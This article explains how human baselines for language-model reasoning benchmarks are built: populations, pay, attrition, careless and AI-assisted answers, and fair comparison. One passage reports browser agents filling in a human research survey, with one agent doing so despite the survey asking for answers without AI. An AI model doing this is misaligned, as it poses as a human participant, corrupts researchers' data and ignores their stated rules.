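# Comparing language models with non-expert people on reasoning benchmarks

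## Human baselines, reasoning benchmarks and composed questions

A human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark, a standard test for computer systems. Researchers publish it so that readers can compare a system's score with it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a benchmark as a chosen set of questions and answers that allows an objective measurement, unlike the impression someone forms by trying a few questions on a system. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, science, programming and everyday common sense. A reasoning benchmark consists of questions whose answers the test-taker has to work out rather than recall.

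An item is one problem in a benchmark, together with any simpler questions the benchmark's writers make from it. The answer key lists the answers the writers count as correct. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the test-taker's answer matches the key, so 135 matches out of 180 questions gives 75 percent. Keys contain mistakes, so a correct answer can be marked wrong.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of questions about images. Of these, 52 included no human score, and another 28 included a human score but not the number of people who produced it.

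### How a language model takes a test

A language model is a machine-learning system trained to predict the next word of a text. Given a starting text, called a prompt, it continues the text one piece at a time. To test a model on a question, testers put the question in the prompt and read what the model writes next.

If a prompt opens with a few solved problems, a language model tends to answer the next question in the same manner. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. If the solutions also include their reasoning, the model writes out its own, and the technique is called chain-of-thought prompting. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of everyday problems that need both common sense and arithmetic, used both. Its prompt tells the model to answer step by step and to end with a fixed sentence giving the final answer. Two solved problems follow, and then the new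 question. One of the solved problems gives the number of restaurants in Kuala Lumpur (4,500), Albuquerque (653) and Dubai (13,000) and asks how many the Asian cities have in total. The solution adds the figures for Kuala Lumpur and Dubai, 4,500 and 13,000, to get 17,500. When the answer is a number, a program checks the last number in the model's response against the answer key.

The examples show the model what form of answer the tester wants and what sort of reasoning leads there, without retraining it. Writing out the reasoning also helps because each word the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Once the model has written "Kuala Lumpur and Dubai", it can use those words when it calculates the sum.

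Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it, and testers can often choose how much of this "thinking" to allow. A model's score depends on the prompt and can also depend heavily on this setting. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on groups of four closely related elementary tasks and counted a group as solved only if the model got every task right four times. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 8.0 percent of the groups with thinking turned off and 44.7 percent with thinking set high.

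### What a human baseline is for

Researchers collect human scores to check that a test is solvable, to give its scores a scale, and to support a claim that a system has reached or passed human ability. These purposes require different people, so a baseline that serves one well may be useless for another.

Checking that questions are solvable is the least demanding use of a human baseline. A question may be ambiguous, lack a fact that the solver needs, or have a wrong answer in the key, and a benchmark full of such questions would make any model look weak. If people who have not seen the key arrive at the keyed answer, the question is probably sound, and it hardly matters who those people are. Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people and threw out the 64 that fewer than three of them solved. The average person scored 80.3 percent on the full set and 90.8 percent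 on the 136 questions that survived this filter and a later audit. Some of that rise comes from the filter itself, because the human score cannot fall below 75 percent when at least three of four people solved every remaining question. The higher figure is good evidence that the questions have findable answers, but it is a poor guide to how well people do on tasks of this type.

*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about collections of workplace documents, also shows the difference between how well people answer questions and whether the questions are sound. Graduate researchers answered 82.5 percent of a 40-question sample correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for the strongest model. They then reviewed all 40 questions using the reference solutions and confirmed every answer in the key, including those for questions they had first got wrong.

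Readers can mistake a check that a benchmark is solvable for a measurement of ordinary people's ability. V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95 percent. Kang and colleagues gave 96 of its items to people recruited online, with a fixed image size and only two answer options, and they averaged 60.6 percent under the most favourable viewing condition. The two scores come from different procedures, so they don't contradict each other, and Kang and colleagues note that such published scores were only meant to show that the tasks could be done.

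A model's score of 70 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how people score on the same test, since most adults might get 95 percent or 30. Researchers therefore have to choose a population and find out how its scores are distributed. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults would do the same tasks as the system under the same conditions, and the system's result would be the percentage of people it outscores. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. For *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting how scientific experiments turn out, the researchers wanted an expert scale. Of their participants, 74.4 percent held doctorates, and each answered questions in a matching field.

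The broadest human baseline is the whole world's population. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use it in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, where they define a question's difficulty level as *L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), with *p* the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues had language models extrapolate *p* from the published results of school and cognitive tests. The scale is therefore only as good as the extrapolation, but it does make clear which humans "human-level" refers to.

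There is no agreed threshold for calling a system "superhuman". Kearns uses the word for scores above average human accuracy, as is common in research on language models. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with games, where IBM's Deep Blue had to face the chess champion Garry Kasparov and IBM's Watson met the *Jeopardy!* quiz show champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Burnell and colleagues distinguish several thresholds. A system above the median in every faculty they list matches at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile matches almost anyone in it. Beating the sample's best scorer would be a stricter test still, though they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

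Suppose five people take a test of 100 questions and score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 95, while a model scores 75. The model beats the human mean of 71 and three of the five people, but trails the best of them by 20 points. If at least one of the five solved each question, then people can solve every question on the test, although nobody scored 100. A headline writer could cite this one experiment to call the model "superhuman", "better than most people" or "well short of human ability". A baseline of ordinary, untrained people can support the claim "better than most people" if the five resemble the people that phrase is supposed to cover, but it cannot support a claim about the best human performers.

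### The dispute over superhuman scores in 2023

By early 2023, systems had overtaken the human baseline on several well-known tests of language understanding. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tasks, people ranked eighth overall, and the best systems beat them on six tasks. On SQuAD2.0, a test of reading comprehension, people ranked thirtieth. Some researchers concluded that the tasks were solved.

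Declerck and colleagues examined how the human scores were produced and found that people and systems had often not taken the same test. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no questions, the systems answered the whole test set, while people answered 100 questions, about 3 percent of it. With so few questions, chance in which ones are selected can shift a score of 89 percent by roughly 6 points in either direction, which is more than the best system's 3.4-point lead over people. Most tasks used the majority vote of several people as the human answer, but one averaged individuals' scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, with some rates undisclosed, and poorly paid workers may not have tried very hard.

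Some of the answer keys were plainly wrong. One passage explained that shower gel is a good substitute for shampoo, but the answer marked correct was that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader would lose that mark. A system trained on thousands of similar items may have learned an accidental pattern that leads it to the keyed answer, so these errors do not necessarily lower human and model scores equally.

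Declerck and colleagues judged the superhuman claims "not adequately grounded", and were just as firm that the evidence could not establish that people were still better. Most of the systems had been trained for individual tasks, and current models are far more capable. Their criticism of the comparison still applies, because a stronger model does not make a human score based on a small fraction of the questions any more reliable. The problem matters less when the margin is large, since a sampling error of six points can reverse a three-point lead but would have little effect on a thirty-point lead.

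### Composed questions

An overall score, even a fair one, does not show where a test-taker goes wrong. One way to find out is to test each step of a problem separately, which AgentCoMa makes possible. Each item contains a composed question that requires two steps, one of which uses the result of the other, and two sub-questions, each of which covers one step and supplies everything needed for it.

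In one item, the solver is tidying a garage with a power drill, a leaf blower, three extension cords, six hammers and seven screwdrivers. The solver must put everything electrical into a weatherproof cabinet.

| Version | What the solver is told | What the solver must find | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice alone | The kinds of tool, without numbers, and the rule about electrical items | Which tools go in the cabinet | Power drill, extension cords, leaf blower |
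| Arithmetic alone | The numbers of all the tools, and that the drill, cords and leaf blower go in the cabinet | How many items go in | 5 |
| Both combined | The numbers of all the tools, and the rule about electrical items | How many items go in | 5 |

The choice takes a little everyday knowledge, chiefly that an extension cord counts as electrical. The arithmetic is 1 + 3 + 1. All the facts in the combined version appear in the other two, but the solver also has to notice that a choice is needed before counting, make it without being prompted, and stick to it while adding. A wrong answer can help identify the mistake. Someone who answers 18 has probably counted every tool in the garage, and someone who answers 2 has probably left out the cords.

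People and models may score about the same on the choice alone and on the arithmetic alone, but differ widely when the two are combined. Alazraki and colleagues reported this for 61 models, whose accuracy fell by nearly 30 percentage points on average when the steps were combined, while people without specialist training did about as well on the combined questions as on the separate steps. Models show something similar within mathematics. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), models were classed as solving the steps but failing the whole problem in 33 to 48 percent of problem families, depending on the model. Some of these cases were grading errors, such as correct answers that the checking program could not read. Without these cases, the range was 24 to 37 percent.

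Anyone can be expected to score lower on the combined questions than on either step alone, because there are two chances to make a mistake. A solver who gets the choice wrong on 10 percent of items, and the arithmetic wrong on a different 10 percent, gets both steps right on 80 percent. A score of 80 percent on the combined questions would therefore be expected. A score of 50 percent would mean that the solver was failing some questions even though it could do both steps separately.

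## Who the non-experts are and how they are recruited

A non-expert annotator answers benchmark questions without specialist training in the subject. Both a school leaver and a physicist answering biology questions fit this definition. Researchers choose which non-experts to test by defining a population and recruiting from it. They also decide how to screen participants, explain the task, provide practice, set pay, check answers and handle people who leave early. Any of these decisions can move the human score by several points.

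Readers often can't find out what the researchers decided. In the audit by Kang and colleagues, only one of the 49 image benchmark reports that gave a human baseline stated a time limit for participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should describe who the human participants were, how they were found and what was done to get their best performance.

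### Choosing the population

Many benchmarks use online workers, who may have no more than secondary schooling. AgentCoMa's 45 human participants were crowdworkers. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of 1,604 multiple-choice questions with at least two correct options each, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. These workers could look up unfamiliar terms on Google or Wikipedia, and they picked exactly the right set of options 17.9 percent of the time. Other benchmarks, such as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, recruit members of the public to take the test in person.

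"Non-expert" has a much more demanding meaning in GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its "skilled non-experts" held or were pursuing doctorates in other fields, and From the New World's *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark* notes that they also had incentives to do well. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They scored 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four options. Experts in the relevant field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after adjusting for flawed cases they identified in retrospect.

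If a person either works out the answer or guesses blindly, a score of 34 percent means they worked out only 12 percent of the questions, because 12 + 0.25 × 88 = 34. On the same assumption, the experts' score of 65 percent means they worked out about 53 percent.

These non-experts don't represent the general public. They had years of practice with technical material, and most adults would probably score even closer to 25 percent. A model that scores 40 percent has beaten capable researchers working outside their field, so calling it "better than non-experts" understates the result.

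The 34 percent figure is also misapplied to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 hard questions. *All evaluations*, a list of tests from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gives the human scores on Diamond as 65 percent for experts and 34 percent for non-experts, but *Sanity Checks* gives the same figures for GPQA as a whole. Diamond includes a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts got it wrong. This selection raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts', so neither figure carries over to the subset.

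In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 300 senior medical students who had completed formal psychiatry training but had not yet qualified as doctors. Six students answered each of the 1,737 questions, or about 35 questions per student. The students' average score was 30.85 percent.

The medical students probably scored so low largely because of the questions. Lin and colleagues started with 8,849 questions, ran 13 language models on them, and kept only those that fewer than nine models answered correctly. A published screenshot of the students' interface also shows two questions in English and one in Chinese, so the students, who attend a medical school in Shandong, probably read part of the test in a second language. The best model that Lin and colleagues trained scored 32.35 percent, 1.5 points above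 the students. Because this comparison used trainees and questions selected to be hard for models, it shows little about how the model would compare with untrained people or with psychiatrists.

Experts' scores also vary widely depending on how well the questions match their field. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of explanatory reasoning in chemistry, eight chemists answered 600 questions and averaged 73.3 percent. One scored 94.1 percent on questions from their own specialty. A chemist may score not much higher than a non-expert on questions about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry.

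### Finding and screening participants

Researchers can rarely recruit a representative sample of the people they want to describe. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI systems playing a human character stay consistent, recruited 63 people through snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. It paid each participant $30 and recruited in five waves, stopping when the human scores had stabilized. Most participants were in their twenties to forties, and Koreans were overrepresented. The stable scores suggest that recruiting more people from the same network would have changed the results little, but they don't show how people outside that network would score.

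With very few participants, one person can change the baseline substantially. The human score in *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a test of knowledge of British public health guidance, came from five people who split 600 questions. If each answered about 120, one person scoring 40 percent instead of 90 would lower the baseline by 10 points.

Researchers then screen the people they have found. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about when to follow or depart from a rule, accepted only workers aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of practical biology tasks for AI agents, screened for experts by checking résumés for a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and at least two years of Python programming.

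Strict screening raises the human score if the quality it selects for helps with the task. This is fine when that quality is part of the population's definition, but misleading when researchers screen for ability and then present the remaining people as typical adults.

### A worked example: H-ARC

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows one or more pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The study covered all 400 puzzles in ARC's training set and all 400 in its evaluation set, which was harder for people.

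LeGris and colleagues recruited participants aged 18 to 77 through CloudResearch, a service they chose to get better data from Mechanical Turk. Participants watched animated instructions and had to solve a fairly simple practice puzzle before continuing. They had to build their answers on screen by resizing a grid and colouring its cells, so without practice some would have lost marks for mishandling the tools even though they had found the rule.

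Workers then took a comprehension quiz with unlimited attempts. This teaches people the instructions without excluding those who need longer to learn them. If LeGris and colleagues had rejected everyone who failed the first time, the remaining workers would probably have scored higher, and they would have represented a narrower group.

The first 241 participants then received ten random puzzles each, but LeGris and colleagues cut the number to five for everyone after them to discourage people from dropping out. Participants had three attempts at each puzzle. Individual puzzles had no time limit, but the session was limited to 90 minutes. Participants earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly selected puzzle and described their solution adequately. Sessions on the evaluation set lasted just under 29 minutes on average, so base pay was about $21 an hour.

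Of the 946 people who took puzzles from the evaluation set, 242 left before the end, most without giving a reason, and 13.3 percent of the expected results were missing. The average accuracy on the rest was 64.2 percent, though nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. That average is too high if people left because the puzzles were too hard, since the puzzles they would have failed are missing from it, but it may be about right if they left because their internet connection broke.

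LeGris and colleagues therefore calculated two extremes. For each person who left early, they drew random puzzles to make up the missing number. They counted these all as failures in the pessimistic case and as successes in the optimistic case. They ran each simulation 1,000 times and averaged the results, which gave a range of 55.9 to 68.9 percent.

A short calculation gives almost the same range. If *a* is the observed accuracy and *m* is the share of results that are missing, the full accuracy must lie between (1 − *m*)*a* and (1 − *m*)*a* + *m*. With *a* = 64.2 percent and *m* = 13.3 percent, the limits are 55.7 and 69.0 percent. The limits are always *m* apart, so a study that loses 13 percent of its results has 13 percentage points of uncertainty unless the researchers assume something about the people who left.

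It is usually reasonable to assume something about how people who left would have done on the remaining puzzles. LeGris and colleagues call it "somewhat unrealistic" to assume that they would have failed every one or solved every one. If they had solved 40 percent of the remaining puzzles, the average would have been 61 percent.

### What the pay rewards

The H-ARC averages come from Mechanical Turk workers paid at a particular rate, and LeGris and colleagues warn that paying more for correct answers only might have changed those averages. People paid a flat fee earn the same whether they think hard or guess. Paying for correct answers gives them a reason to think, but it can also influence which questions they attempt.

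Suppose a session lasts 90 minutes, and people earn $5 for each puzzle they solve and may skip any puzzle. An easy puzzle that takes five minutes and that people almost always solve pays about a dollar a minute. A hard one that takes 30 minutes and that people solve half the time pays $2.50 on average, or about 8 cents a minute. Anyone trying to earn the most money should skip the hard puzzle as long as easier ones remain.

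The effect on the baseline depends on how the researchers treat skipped puzzles. Counting them as failures makes hard puzzles look harder for people than they are, because some of those who skipped could have solved them with more time. Leaving them out makes the same puzzles look easier than they are, because the people who attempted them were mostly those who already had an idea of how to solve them. H-ARC's bonus largely avoids this problem, since participants did not know which puzzle would count towards it and had no reason to favour the easy ones. But the bonus was only one dollar, which gave participants little reason to spend another ten minutes on a hard puzzle.

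Paying people per finished task rewards them for rushing. Liu and colleagues paid biologists $200 per finished task, with a limit of five hours. A biologist who submitted the first plausible solution after two hours would earn $100 an hour, compared with $40 an hour for one who took all five. *SATA-BENCH* paid workers 84 cents per question and required them to spend at least two minutes on each, which capped earnings at about $25 an hour. A minimum time removes the reward for rushing, but workers can spend the two minutes doing something else.

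### Careless answers

Some participants click through a test without reading it. To catch them, *GAIN* included dummy scenarios whose text told the worker which action to select. *SATA-BENCH* added decoy options to each question, and selecting them showed that a worker wasn't paying attention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends watching for very fast completions, identical responses, long runs of the same option and duplicate IP addresses.

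Careless answers usually lower a baseline, because a random choice among four options is right 25 percent of the time and a random typed answer is almost never right. They raise it when a test is so hard or misleading that people who try do worse than chance.

Excluding careless participants makes the human baseline more accurate, but excluding people because they scored badly can inflate it. Suppose eight of ten workers score 80 percent and the other two score 30 percent, for an average of 70 percent. If the two low scorers clicked at random, the correct baseline for attentive people is 80 percent. If they tried but found the questions difficult, it is 70 percent, and excluding them inflates the baseline by 10 points. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the scores alone, but a dummy question that anyone can answer by reading it may show whether the workers were paying attention.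 This is also why *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to fix their exclusion rules before they can see how each exclusion changes the result.

### Answers from AI

An online worker can also use a chatbot to answer the questions. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how common this was in July and August 2025. They gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what the participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if a participant both copied text from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI.

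On Prolific, a recruitment platform aimed at academic researchers, 8 percent of participants met these criteria, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin recruited about 50 people from each platform and required all of them to live in the United States and have more than 98 percent of their past work approved. They cite earlier estimates, from other tasks and methods, of about 21 to 46 percent.

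These rates come from a survey with written answers and may not hold for a reasoning test. A chatbot is harder to use on H-ARC, for instance, where people had to colour in grids. Still, the rates differed tenfold between two platforms with identical screening, which is a good reason to ask where a benchmark found its participants.

Hidden AI use can raise or lower a human baseline. Let *h* be people's own accuracy, *c* the accuracy of the chatbot they consult, and *q* the share of answers they copy from it. If they copy equally often on easy and hard questions, the measured human score is (1 − *q*)*h* + *qc*. The same formula works for careless answers, with the accuracy of random clicking in place of *c*. In the following example, people's own accuracy is 70 percent and one answer in five comes from a chatbot or random clicking.

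| Source of one answer in five | Accuracy of those answers | Measured human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among four options | 25% | 61% |
| Random typed answers | About 0% | 56% |
| Chatbot that does better than people | 95% | 75% |
| Chatbot that does worse than people | 40% | 64% |

When workers take answers from a chatbot, the human score moves towards the chatbot's score. If they consult the model under test, or one of equal accuracy, the measured difference between people and model shrinks to (1 − *q*) times the true difference, where *q* is the share of answers that come from AI. With one answer in five from AI, a true lead of 30 points appears as 24, whether people or the model are ahead. Hidden AI use therefore makes people and models look more alike than they are, which is a problem for any study that reports parity. On composed questions that people handle better than models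 do, it would understate the human lead.

Workers who use a chatbot do not always copy its answers. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood a paragraph. Three commercial chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4 percent of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9 percent of the other participants. Xu and Malkin attribute this to some people letting a chatbot write their longer answers but clicking through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. If they are right, one participant can introduce both kinds of error, and the researchers may not know whether the total score has gone up or down.

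### Keeping AI out of the baseline

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from crowdworkers. Of these, 67.7 percent reported warning against AI use and 61.3 percent reported using attention checks. Both are weak protection. Chatbots easily pass typical attention checks. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, suspected use fell from 8 percent to zero, but with 50 people in each group, that is a difference of four cases, which could be chance.

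Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5 percent of participants on Mechanical Turk may have used AI even when copy and paste was blocked, and 29.4 percent gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Discarding the fastest participants would not have helped, because in the groups that could copy and paste, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six. This difference could be due to chance.

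Software can now complete a whole survey on its own. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested browser agents, programs that operate websites on a user's behalf. Perplexity's agent completed the basic survey in all ten runs when they told it only to fill in the form. Anthropic's Claude agent entered its answers without pasting, so the block on copy and paste did not stop it. When the survey itself asked for answers without AI, Claude completed none of the 30 runs, while Perplexity's agent completed seven.

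For *ABC-Bench*, Liu and colleagues told their biologists not to use AI, checked screenshots taken through the freelance marketplace Upwork, and compared each submission with answers that AI models had produced. Screenshots make cheating riskier but do not show what a worker does on a second device.

Supervised testing gives researchers more control. Lin and colleagues tested their medical students in supervised classroom sessions, but at least some students submitted their answers on mobile phones, so much of the control depended on how closely the supervisors watched. Supervision also limits who can take part, because everyone has to come to the same place, and all 300 students came from one university. Xu and Malkin suggest that recruitment platforms offer locked-down browsers like those that some universities require for exams on students' own computers. These browsers block other programs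 during the test, so researchers could have some control while still recruiting from a wider pool, but a worker could still photograph the screen with a phone.

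## Giving people and models the same test

The participants in H-ARC learned how the task worked before they saw their first real puzzle. If a researcher gives a model the same puzzles with nothing else in the prompt, the model gets a different test, because the people already knew what kind of answer counted and how to enter it. If the people score higher, their lead could come from better reasoning or from better preparation.

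### Competence and performance

Competence is what a person or system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a given test. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", so the mistake is a failure of performance. An English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the competence itself.

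Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to distinguish a missing ability from a failure with some other cause. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Yet when researchers showed them objects floating without support, they stared longer than they did at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. They apparently expected things to fall, and dropped their toys because they couldn't control their hands well. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn grammar than a failure to speak would be, because signing doesn't require a vocal tract.

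Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it accounts for the different obstacles people and models face, and describes three ways to do this, all with examples from image recognition.

One way to give people and models the same test is to give the model a human limitation. Researchers can make an image classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog by altering the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Some of these alterations are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so they never reach the people looking at it. When researchers designed alterations to fool a classifier that received images through a simulated human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.

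Researchers can also test people under the same limitation as the machine. Some classifiers must choose labels from a fixed list, so their labels for abstract patterns can seem absurd, such as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". When people had to choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

The remaining method is to adapt the task to people and machines separately. In one study, people's ability to recognise a cropped image dropped sharply once the crop fell below a certain size, while machines' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had selected the crops using people's responses. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with crops selected using the machine's responses, and the difference disappeared.

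A fair test can also confirm a difference. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best neural network still did no better than chance after a million. The researchers who found this suspected that the networks needed feedback connections like those in the brain. Funke and colleagues later reported that such connections might not be necessary, although Firestone describes their alternative as inefficient. Failing a fair test is therefore strong evidence about the systems tested, but weaker evidence about what a different design could do.

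### Deciding which failures to excuse

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers unevenly apply the distinction between ability and test performance. When a person does badly on a test, psychologists consider whether nerves or a misunderstanding got in the way. When a language model does well, researchers ask whether it memorised the answers, but when it does badly, they tend to treat the failure as a lack of ability. Millière and Rathkopf regard this as a form of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without justifying those standards. They support the claim with examples rather than a survey of the literature, so it is unclear how common the habit is.

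When researchers overlook an excuse for a poor score, it is usually an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward by two. Webb and colleagues found that models did at least as well as the average person on puzzles like this. Lewis and Mitchell then found that models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did poorly without a programming tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet on the page.

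If a model's defenders can excuse a failure because the task required counting, they can always find another excuse, such as a long prompt or an unfamiliar format, and no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf accept a task demand as an excuse only if it lowers the score and is independent of the ability under test.

Researchers can check the first condition by removing the demand. If counting is the problem in the letter puzzles, numbering the letters should restore the model's accuracy. If accuracy stays low, counting does not excuse the errors. The second condition depends on what the test is for. Poor arithmetic may excuse a wrong answer on a test of analogies, but not on a test of arithmetic. A composed question tests, in part, whether the model can carry the result of one step into the next, so a model that loses the result has failed the test.

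An unsuitable test can also hide what people can do. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, studied garbled recordings that speech-recognition software could recognize but no human listener had been able to transcribe. They ran five experiments with 100 online workers each. People who could not easily transcribe the recordings could still tell them from the same recordings played backwards, finish common phrases that the recordings began, and solve simple sums spoken in them.

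People's ability is also easy to overestimate. Buckner (2019) argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics compare machines with an inflated idea of what people can do, and examine human performance much less sceptically. Testing real people, as in H-ARC, is a good way to correct this.

### Lampinen's study of nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one clause sits inside another. "Holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" with "keys". Linguists use such sentences to test whether a reader or a model tracks grammatical structure or just matches each verb to a nearby noun.

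The human results come from *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), which tested 61 psychology students in Milan. The students judged Italian sentences, some with a verb in the wrong form, and their error rate was the share of these errors they missed. They found the inner verb harder than the outer one but still did better than chance.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on similar sentences in English. They supplied the beginning of each sentence and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct and incorrect verb forms. With "the man holds" as the inner clause, the models made almost no mistakes on "holds". Adding three words to that clause pushed them below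 chance for one combination of singular and plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds".

However, Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the students had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. Lampinen therefore gave some preparation to DeepMind's Chinchilla, in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each prompt contained two or eight example sentences before the test sentence.

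Lappin (2026) summarises the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With only two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nested sentences. The larger version beat people on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both versions significantly. The two-example prompt still contained less information than the students' instructions. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models also handled deeper nesting than the students had faced.

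Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after training, the students seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure. The original study had therefore given people practice that the models did not get.

Model strength alone does not seem to explain why Chinchilla did better than GPT-2. Millière notes that GPT-3, which is larger than either version of Chinchilla, also failed to beat chance on the difficult sentences when it had no examples. The improvement from two examples to eight occurred within the same model.

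A more serious problem is that people and models did not do quite the same task. The students had to notice a mistake in a sentence, while GPT-2 only had to assign a higher probability to one verb form than to another. A student who accepts doubtful sentences will miss many mistakes, but comparing two probabilities can't produce this kind of error. Adding examples to the prompt does not remove this difference. Lampinen's results undermine the claim that language models can't handle nested sentences, but they are weaker evidence that models handle them better than people do.

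*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six models newer than GPT-2 and Chinchilla on 360 sentences with up to six levels of nesting. Its 9,720 questions tested comprehension, such as who did what to whom, so it did not repeat Lampinen's experiment. Accuracy fell as the nesting deepened. The models also did worse when a sentence described something implausible, and this difference grew with depth to more than 25 percentage points. Models trained to reason at length did better but sometimes still chose the plausible meaning over the grammatical one. A model may therefore pick the right verb form and still misunderstand the sentence.

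*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) questions whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. People struggle with nested sentences because their time and working memory are limited, but according to the paper, there is no reason to think that more of either would change what a language model does. The reasoning models do more work before answering and are more accurate, which is some evidence against this claim, but it isn't conclusive because they have also been trained differently.

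### How the form of the answer affects the score

GPT-2 and the students in Milan had to give different kinds of answer. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much such a difference can matter. They tested the same ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

For two reasoning tasks, the models had to either produce the answer or assign it a higher probability than the alternatives. One task was to complete patterns of digits. The other was to solve trick problems, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. The coat costs $1.50, but the intuitive answer is $3. For grammar, Hu and Frank either asked the models which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one they assigned the higher probability. One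 pair was "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In a fourth task, the models had to predict the last word of a passage, with or without a question asking for it.

Models generally scored higher on the less demanding versions. On every task except the trick problems, the difference shrank significantly as models got larger. Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

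Guessing could account for part of the result on the reasoning tasks. A model with no idea of the answer will pick the right one of two options about half the time, but will almost never produce it unaided. Guessing alone can therefore create a difference of about 50 percentage points, even if the model has no hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the grammar result, because a guess is right half the time in both versions. However, that result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and some of the models scored barely above chance when asked directly.

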